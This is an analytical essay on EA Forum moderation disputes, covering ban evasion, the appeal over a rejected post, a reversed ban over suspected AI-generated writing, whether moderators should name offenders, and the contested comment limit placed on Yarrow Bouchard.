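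Charles He had already been banned three times when the moderators banned him for six months in 2022 for a serious insult, hostile comments and personal attacks in one thread. That December they concluded that he had used several new accounts during the ban, and extended it to ten years, until 20 December 2032. They were about 99% certain that at least one of the accounts was his, though not more than 99% certain about any single one. They extended the bans on all the suspected accounts and invited the owners to write in if the moderators had made a mistake. They later found another account they believed was his and made his ban indefinite, subject to appeal.

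A user writing as Charles He posted a public defence under the username "definitely not charles he 1". He listed four of the accounts and said there were others, each created after the moderators banned the one before. He said that he found the subterfuge distasteful, had not tried to defeat the tracking, and had given away his identity several times. He considered this a protest and denied gaining anything from it. The contributions he defended included criticism of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried's business, reassurance about CEA's finances, and a plea not to downvote journalists automatically. He also thought that users who receive very long bans should have a short period in which to reply.

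With the evasion conceded, the dispute over Charles He's ten-year ban was about whether it was proportionate. One user called evading a ban a "relatively small crime" and pointed out that his comments had been improving. Another replied that moderation means little if people can decide that it doesn't apply to them, and that he had already received a lot of slack. That user still thought the ten-year term "kind of silly" and preferred an indefinite ban with a review after a while. A third user also proposed an indefinite suspension, with permission to seek reinstatement after a stated period.

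Reviewing a ban after, say, two years would be better than setting a fixed term of ten or twenty years. Nobody can predict how a person will behave in 2032 or 2042, and a long fixed term gives them little reason to improve before then. At the review, the moderators could readmit the person if they had stopped evading bans and keep them out if they had not.

### An appeal that succeeded in part

A user called dstudiocode submitted a post that ended by asking whether murdering a meat-eater should be considered "ethical". Moderators rejected the post and banned its author for a month, citing content that "could be interpreted as promoting violence or illegal activities".

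Richard Ngo and Neel Nanda, two well-known AI safety researchers, appealed. Ngo argued that the question was purely hypothetical, like the philosophers' question of whether one may push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, or Peter Singer's thought experiments about infanticide. Ngo also objected to the words "could be interpreted as", since a writer would have to guard against every possible reading. But Ngo had read a different post by the same user, because nobody outside the team could see the rejected one. When a moderator pointed this out, Ngo partly withdrew the complaint.

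The moderator who had announced the ban apologised for the message, which was rushed and used template language the moderator had disliked even at the time. Two other moderators and an adviser then reviewed the case. None of them had taken part in the original decision.

They first considered the rule against material that advocates major harm or illegal activity, or that readers may easily take that way. All three thought the Forum should have some such rule, but they disagreed about whether the post broke it. The member who wrote up the decision thought it did not, because it contained no call to action. The other two thought it did, even as a philosophical question. They distinguished it from earlier discussions of the "meat-eater problem", which concern whether saving a person's life does more harm than good if that person will eat factory-farmed animals. Those discussions were about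 whether to donate, while the post was about whether to kill. One of the two favoured a temporary ban and the other a warning.

The decision then depended on the user's record. After 8 posts and 30 comments, dstudiocode had a karma score of −38. The user had repeatedly submitted similar material that the panel considered poor, including five posts in eight days. Shortly before the ban, a second account had tried to post similar content. The panel was more than 99% confident that this account belonged to dstudiocode, who appeared to lie when a member of the Forum team asked about it. All three reviewers agreed that this record justified at least a rate limit.

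They therefore replaced the ban with a warning and, for the three weeks left of the original month, a limit of one comment every three days and one post a week. They acknowledged that the Forum had no official policy on rate limits. They also voted two to one not to publish the rejected post.

Ngo welcomed the rate limit but thought the rule would discourage important arguments. Ngo also thought that refusing even to quote the post treated words as dangerous in themselves, but worried more that EA, which had grown out of uncomfortable questions, might need more of them to discover its own mistakes. A user who runs health programmes answered that people could discuss the same problem without mentioning murder, and that a public forum with many newcomers was a poor place for it. Another user favoured a simple ban on hypotheticals about murdering identifiable groups, because moderators could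 hardly decide fairly which groups people may ask about. Someone replied by asking whether users could still discuss the death penalty.

One user supported removing the post but not punishing its author. They argued that a penalty requires either clear notice of how moderators interpret the rule or content that a reasonable person would recognise as a breach. This is the best objection to the original ban, at least as the moderators first justified it. The repeated posts and the second account were a much stronger reason for the ban, but the moderators had left them out of the announcement.

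A similar problem arose when brook announced a one-month ban on another user for "promoting violence on the forum". Someone who had read that user's public comments found the description inaccurate or at least misleading, but acknowledged that the ban might concern a deleted comment or a private message. Readers cannot judge a decision if the moderators provide neither the offending text nor a fair description of it.

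### Mistakes and outside review

In the clearest reversal, the moderators banned a user called Vee for a year because Vee's posts seemed to be largely AI-generated and it was unclear whether Vee had thought about them carefully. Detection programs gave the text different scores, but the moderators considered their suspicion likely enough to act on, since waiting for near-certainty would let in too much spam. They later lifted the ban, explained that they were new to the tools and had made a mistake, and apologised. A label or a private question would have harmed Vee much less while they checked.

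Anyone can appeal a decision through an online form, for themselves or for somebody else, and may do so anonymously. The moderators, the Forum team and some people at CEA can see the submissions. According to the guide, the team is working on a formal process in which someone outside the moderation team will review every submission. A user quoted this statement years ago, after the ban for more than 200 double votes, and it was still in the guide in September 2026, with no description of a working process.

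One user asked who would decide appeals, how much they would defer to the moderators' first decision, and whether they could talk with the moderators without the banned person present. The user also wanted moderators to wait for the appeal's result before announcing a ban that might make someone look dishonest. Another user suggested an immediate but unannounced temporary ban to protect the site in the meantime.

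The dstudiocode panel was independent of the first decision but not of the moderation team, so it did not fulfil the promise. It was also not a typical appeal. The reviewers explained that they had put in so much effort because established users had made serious points, and that they could not do this for most cases involving new users or those in poor standing. A small team has limited time, but an unknown user with no prominent friends is the least able to get a mistaken ban noticed and would benefit most from an outside reviewer.

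### Should moderators name offenders?

The moderators have been inconsistent about naming users. In a case involving 13 double votes, they first named the user, then removed the name and said they were rethinking their policy. In a case involving 12 double votes, they named a pseudonymous account with three comments, and in an earlier case they named an account that used the person's real name. Both bans apply to the person and not just the account, but an employer searching for the person's real name would find only the ban announced under that name.

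Opponents of naming banned users argue that this damage can be much worse than a month's ban. One user compared upvoting one's own comments to retouching a photograph for a dating app, and argued that most people would stop if a moderator privately told them to, in which case the public would have little reason to know. The same user thought that downvoting comments just because one disagrees with them did more harm to discussion, and that moderators singled out self-voting because it was easier to catch.

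One supporter of publishing offenders' names compared self-voting to printing counterfeit money, though nowhere near as serious. This user argued that readers can be trusted to treat self-voting as trivial if it is, and have an interest in knowing about it if it reveals dishonesty, especially after the collapse of FTX. Another supporter thought that announcements help users see whether moderators act on good evidence and treat people consistently. A third user, who had mixed feelings about publishing names, expected double voting to surge if everyone knew that a first offence would bring only a private warning.

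Moderators could meet much of the demand for accountability by publishing the conduct, the evidence and the penalty without the name, as the table above does. Names become more useful when users suspect favouritism, because nobody can compare the treatment of insiders and critics without knowing who they are. The argument that naming deters double voting is weaker, because nobody in the debate produced evidence for it. One user proposed a penalty that would prevent double voting more directly, by permanently removing the offender's votes and right to extra accounts.

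Some users sought a compromise in which moderators would name people for a sustained attempt to mislead readers, particularly for an employer's benefit, but not for a brief lapse. Another wanted anyone accused of deception to have a chance to reply publicly, since readers cannot inspect the voting data. The moderators offered to consider featuring a response from the user with more than 200 double votes, who had appealed. The guide lets moderators decide when to explain a ban publicly, even if doing so threatens someone's anonymity.

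## Disputes over moderating critics and heated threads

In January 2026 the moderators limited Yarrow Bouchard to two comments a week and warned her that a full ban might follow. They did not announce the limit. Bouchard doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas, will arrive soon, and many of the Forum's most active users disagree. Other users learned of the limit later in the year, when somebody asked why she couldn't discuss her new essays on the Forum.

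### The limit on Yarrow Bouchard

Bouchard had already run into a different restriction, the automatic rate limits that the moderators adopted from LessWrong in mid-2025. Cheng explained in *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies* that these mostly affect users who have low karma or whose recent contributions many people have downvoted. In December, Bouchard complained in *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard, 2023), her running page of short posts, that the software had limited her to one comment a day until her new comments earned 25 net karma. Her account was two and a half years old and had more than 1,000 karma. She said her comments with negative scores included a criticism of a survey's method that the survey's publisher later accepted, and a correction of a misused machine learning term.

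Thomas Kwa, another user, replied that people often downvote a comment because they think it is badly reasoned, not merely because they disagree with it. He added that people also downvote those they take for outsiders, especially if they think they have already refuted the same argument. A user called Jason considered a limit of one comment a day a "soft suspension" and objected that anonymous voters, some of whom might be parties to the argument, could impose it on an established user. Jason wanted low scores to trigger a moderator's review instead. A moderator made a decision about Bouchard within weeks, and it was harsher than the automatic restriction.

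By Bouchard's account, Tremlett sent her three private messages, 971 words in all. In the first, he imposed a temporary limit for snarkiness, though no moderator had contacted her before. When she asked for examples, he replied in the second that he had no time to provide them. In the third, he made the limit permanent and gave a new reason, a pattern of "particularly unproductive disagreements" that he attributed to her reading people too literally and being too defensive. Bouchard said she had tried to act on the first complaint, once writing three drafts of a comment to soften its tone. She concluded that the moderators had made an editorial decision about what kinds of disagreement they wanted, but said she might have misunderstood them.

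Tremlett rejected nearly all of this. He wrote that the moderators objected to how Bouchard disagreed with people, above all her repeated sneering and snark, and not to the disagreement itself. He added that, if he remembered correctly, she had once written almost a fifth of the words on the Forum in a week, and that her long comments were often full of misunderstandings that took other people a lot of work to clear up. He took this idea of unequal effort from a LessWrong moderator's post about a user there. Tremlett said the decision had been difficult and had involved many internal documents, and that Bouchard could be a particularly valuable user if she changed her approach a bit. He was speaking for himself and had not checked his reply with the other moderators.

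These reasons are compatible, but each calls for a different remedy, and Bouchard heard them one at a time. She called the figure of a fifth "buck wild" and said she would have responded to it if anyone had told her. It is unclear why nobody did, since it was the only complaint anyone could have checked by counting. A cap on comments also does little about length. Vasco Grilo, who had asked Tremlett to be more open about bans, suggested a weekly word limit if words were the problem.

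Most users who joined the thread thought the limit was a mistake, including some who disagreed with Bouchard. One who had often argued with her found it stressful and thought her reluctant to concede, but said that people could ignore her and that she had caught important errors. Another pointed out that the LessWrong user in Tremlett's comparison was notorious for very short comments, such as a bare request for examples, which took little effort to write but a lot to answer. Bouchard wrote at length and stated her criticisms openly, so readers could simply downvote them.

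On the other side, an infrequent commenter with little time thanked the moderators, saying they often stayed out of discussions because of posts and comments like those in the thread, which a less charitable reader might call a "gish gallop" (making more points than an opponent can answer). The commenter had a stake in the argument, since another participant had cited one of their comments as an example of bad behaviour. But they were probably right that the thread attracted an unrepresentative set of people, because users who have given up on long arguments are unlikely to join this one.

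### Are moderators harder on critics?

Several of Bouchard's defenders suspected the moderators of bias. They argued, roughly, that moderators often penalise people who criticise ideas popular on the Forum, while people who hold those ideas go unpunished for equally bad behaviour, so the moderators must be responding to opinions rather than conduct.

Critics appear often in the public cases. Torres and Charles He both received bans of ten years or more, and the moderators temporarily moved a post attacking Yudkowsky to Personal Blog. Such cases do not show how likely a critic is to be punished, because nobody has published a count of the critics who post without trouble. People who dispute popular ideas also spend more of their time in arguments than people who post research summaries, so they have more chances to break a civility rule. Moderators have sometimes acted against a critic's opponents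 too, for example by banning one of Torres's attackers.

The claim about equally bad conduct is harder to check. Bouchard said that users had called her stupid, accused her of bad faith and used the "Made me laugh" reaction to mock her. She had reported many comments, but moderators removed none of them and replied publicly to only one. A user who expected to disagree with her about AI thought that her opponents were at least equally to blame and had sometimes behaved worse. Tremlett replied that mocking people with the laugh reaction breaks the norms and that, as far as he knew, a moderator had at least sent a message in almost every case. Both accounts could be true, because a private message leaves the reaction in place, so the person mocked and other readers can't tell that a moderator acted.

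In January 2026 a user crossposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. The essay compares the AI warnings of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to theology. Nick Laing, a frequent commenter, said he found it hard to read in good faith because of the founders' business. Bouchard answered that the same reasoning would count against MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, which she said paid them $600,000 and $235,000 a year. She also doubted that their experience would be useful to other employers. Jan Kulveit called this "absolutely incredible nonsense", and later said that people who wouldn't check their thinking with an AI were showing some mixture of motivated reasoning and inability to think.

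In this thread, Addison advised everyone to stop discussing motives. Writing explicitly as a moderator, he also publicly told Kulveit that both of his comments insulting Bouchard broke the norms: "You can disagree with someone without being this insulting." There is no public record of a further penalty for Kulveit, while Bouchard was under an indefinite limit. Still, two rude comments are different from a long record, and Kulveit was hardly speaking for the majority, since several users also thought his claims about the two men's market value were close to nonsense.

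Even if critics do fare worse for similar conduct, their opinions may not be the reason. Bouchard wrote far more than most people, and a moderator can recognise a sneer without taking a position on when AGI will arrive. But a moderator who says a comment is full of misunderstandings, as Tremlett did, has to judge that its author is wrong. Bouchard argued that this made the decision at least partly editorial. When she asked for a representative example, Tremlett said he couldn't spend more time on it, but that many of her comments had negative karma for about this reason. Karma is weak evidence here because, by her account, voters had also downvoted a criticism that turned out to be correct.

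Bias could affect moderation without any moderator intending it. One moderator has estimated that users do 99% of the moderation, by voting, commenting and reporting. If most active users share a view, people who reject it will get more downvotes and probably more reports, and will look like a problem by the time a moderator reads their comments. Addison and Lizka advise moderators to check for bias when someone criticises something they like. The moderators may have done so in Bouchard's case, but nobody outside the team can know. The public evidence doesn't establish that they punished her for her opinions, but Tremlett's explanation doesn't rule it out.

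### Public and private moderation

Tremlett had been reluctant to publicise moderation partly because there was so much of it. Many breaches of civility are minor, and he preferred to send a casual private message rather than embarrass someone publicly. He said a public comment would also discourage him more than a private one. Grilo thought a public comment could also be casual and could state that the breach was minor. He suggested that moderators could also ask the person's permission to publish a private message. He considered publicity most valuable for contentious decisions, when it would also be less embarrassing because readers would be less sure the person had done anything wrong.

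Bouchard cared more about what stayed on the page than about whether moderators wrote publicly or privately, because she thought people learn what a forum allows by seeing what stays up. Moderators could cut an insult from an otherwise acceptable comment, or post a short public request for civility and discuss the details in private.

Privacy makes sense for a first lapse, but much less for an indefinite limit on an established user, because others will notice the user's silence and may draw the wrong conclusion. Tremlett seemed to accept this, writing that it was unfair to leave Bouchard to explain the limit herself and that he would ask the other moderators about bringing back public comments on such decisions. He also liked the idea of a live log showing that moderators had messaged an unnamed user. Such a log would show how often moderators step in, but not whether they do so disproportionately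 with critics.

Regular notices do not appear to have returned. Tremlett was soon away because of a family emergency, and a colleague apologised that the other moderators did not have the capacity to take over the discussion. In October 2026 the newest entry on the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* page was the same as in May, and there was no notice about Bouchard. She had written that she had "about 99% given up" on the Forum, but she still used it. That autumn, in *Invitation for bets*, she offered to bet $20, for charity, against continued explosive growth in the revenue of the AI company Anthropic.

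### Too little, too late

Bouchard also thought the moderators did too little and should step in more often against insults. She argued that a small percentage of users can ruin a site by habitually belittling others. In her view, weak moderation let some users exercise a heckler's veto by making the Forum so unpleasant for anyone they disagreed with that those people left.

The best-documented case of slow moderation began on Sunday 2 April 2023, when a new anonymous user published "A modest proposal for women in EA", a supposed April Fools' post that touched on sexual assault. A moderator noticed the first report about two hours later and started a discussion with the team. Addison proposed a ban in the late afternoon. At about ten that evening, after several more reports, the moderators banned the author and took down the post, which had been up for 11 hours and 30 minutes.

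In a postmortem, the moderator who had let the post through called that decision the key mistake. The moderator had read the post as tasteless satire about EA ignoring reports of sexual assault, and had worried about censoring criticism. Bouchard's defenders wanted moderators to worry more about censoring criticism, but in this case that worry had kept an abusive post on the site. The moderator resolved to consult colleagues before approving newcomers whose first contribution was dubious.

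The moderators thought that the response time was acceptable for a Sunday and that the karma system had worked. The post's karma fell to about −10 within ten minutes and later reached −185, so people browsing the Forum were unlikely to come across it. At least 84% of its views came from Twitter. One user suggested hiding such posts behind a notice that moderators were reviewing them, so the team could think without leaving the text up. Moderators could already return a post to its author's drafts, but readers would see no explanation. The suggestion was good because it would have made a slow decision much less harmful. Another user thought that if moderators are less active at weekends, they should be stricter about what they approve then.

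Aldred had a similar difficulty over the six-month ban of Eugenics-Adjacent for trolling. This user's attacks on groupthink had raised the worry about an echo chamber. Announcing the doubt along with the ban was useful because it showed readers that a moderator had considered possible bias, something they could not see in Bouchard's case.

### Calming a thread without banning anyone

Moderators have milder tools for heated discussions. The simplest is a pinned reminder of the norms, which readers see before the other comments. Tremlett wrote one in about January 2026 for a thread that was likely to attract new users, and Aldred pinned it. In the thread about falling fertility, Cheng pinned another, in which Tremlett pointed out that people can worry about population decline without changing their views on abortion or contraception. Moderators can pin a reminder without accusing anyone, so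 it causes little resentment if the thread would have stayed polite anyway.

A lock is more drastic because it stops everyone from replying, including people who have done nothing wrong, but moderators don't have to decide who started the argument. Aldred locked a thread that had turned into "a personal dispute with only tangential relevance to EA". He asked the participants not to revive the quarrel elsewhere on the Forum and warned that the moderators might ban people who did.

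Addison's comment in the Mechanize thread was a milder step than locking it, but not everyone accepted it. One user replied that money and power probably shape AI development more than arguments do, and that EA had put itself at risk before by ignoring such motives. Yet the quarrel had drawn attention away from the essay. About a week after the essay appeared, Bouchard complained that only one comment had dealt with its substance, while a great many were about whether money had biased somebody. If a moderator had intervened on the first day, more of the discussion might have stayed on the essay.

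In 2025, Cheng made a personal appeal, without the moderator label, to Holly Elmore, who had criticised another user in a thread about pausing AI development. Cheng thanked Elmore but worried that the thread was becoming unproductive and making the Forum feel less safe. Elmore replied that the Forum was already not a safe space for Elmore, who reported "snobby discouragement" on every post since starting to work on a pause. Elmore accepted that this broke no rule about politeness, but thought it defeated the purpose of the Forum, and promised to stop commenting. The complaint shows a limit of civility rules, which make it much easier for moderators to object to a direct attack than to steady, polite condescension. Someone who has put up with that condescension for months may be the one who ends up breaking a rule.

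Moderators can also try to shape a heated discussion before it begins. Early in 2026, Toby Tremlett proposed that users vote on a topic for a debate week (*All of Toby Tremlett's Comments + Replies*). One option asked whether countering democratic backsliding had become more urgent than traditional longtermist concerns. Tremlett warned that the politics policy would require this debate to stay fairly abstract, with active moderation, and reserved the right to disqualify the topic if the team couldn't manage it. When the topic received the most karma, he put off announcing a winner. The person who had led the work on the politics policy asked the team to make an exception, at least as a test. Another user objected that it wasn't very EA to censor a topic because it might be difficult.

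### Should the Forum be stricter?

Shortly after leaving CEA in 2026, Sarah Cheng said that engagement was one of the main things the Forum team measured, and that "drama" both produced the most engagement and led to the worst comment sections. A team that pursued engagement would therefore have reason to tolerate the threads its moderators were trying to calm. Cheng had lost trust in the community's ability to correct itself and thought the "laissez-faire community management of 2021" no longer suited the site. She would prefer a smaller, healthier Forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet.

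Not all users found moderation relaxed in 2021. One thread that year was a complaint that it had become "quite intense", although the moderators were sending only about one warning a month.

Cheng was convinced that the Forum should copy LessWrong's system for rejected content, in which moderators turn down unsuitable submissions from new users and list them publicly. Cheng acknowledged that fewer people would post in the short term. With a public list, outsiders could have read the post that moderators rejected in the dstudiocode case before arguing about it.

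Users had already objected to a milder step in 2025, when Cheng announced that moderators might move weaker posts by new users off the Frontpage. Laing feared that the change would discourage newcomers. Jason pointed out that people often create new accounts to criticise something anonymously, and wanted someone independent of CEA to confirm decisions to demote certain critical posts. Another user found the Forum friendlier than LessWrong and didn't want to lose that. These objections apply more strongly to rejecting a post altogether.

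Stricter moderation would also require more explaining, and the small team has little time for it. In Bouchard's case, the moderators wrote many documents before deciding, gave her no examples, and could not continue the public discussion once Tremlett was away. One of her defenders thought that if moderators cannot explain a penalty because it would take too long, the rule behind it is probably not clear enough for anyone to follow.

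The community corrects itself better in some cases than in others. Voters buried the April Fools' post within minutes, long before the moderators agreed on what to do. Voters are less reliable with an unpopular argument that might be right. If they wrongly downvote one, a stricter moderator who relied on the same votes would only make the mistake worse.
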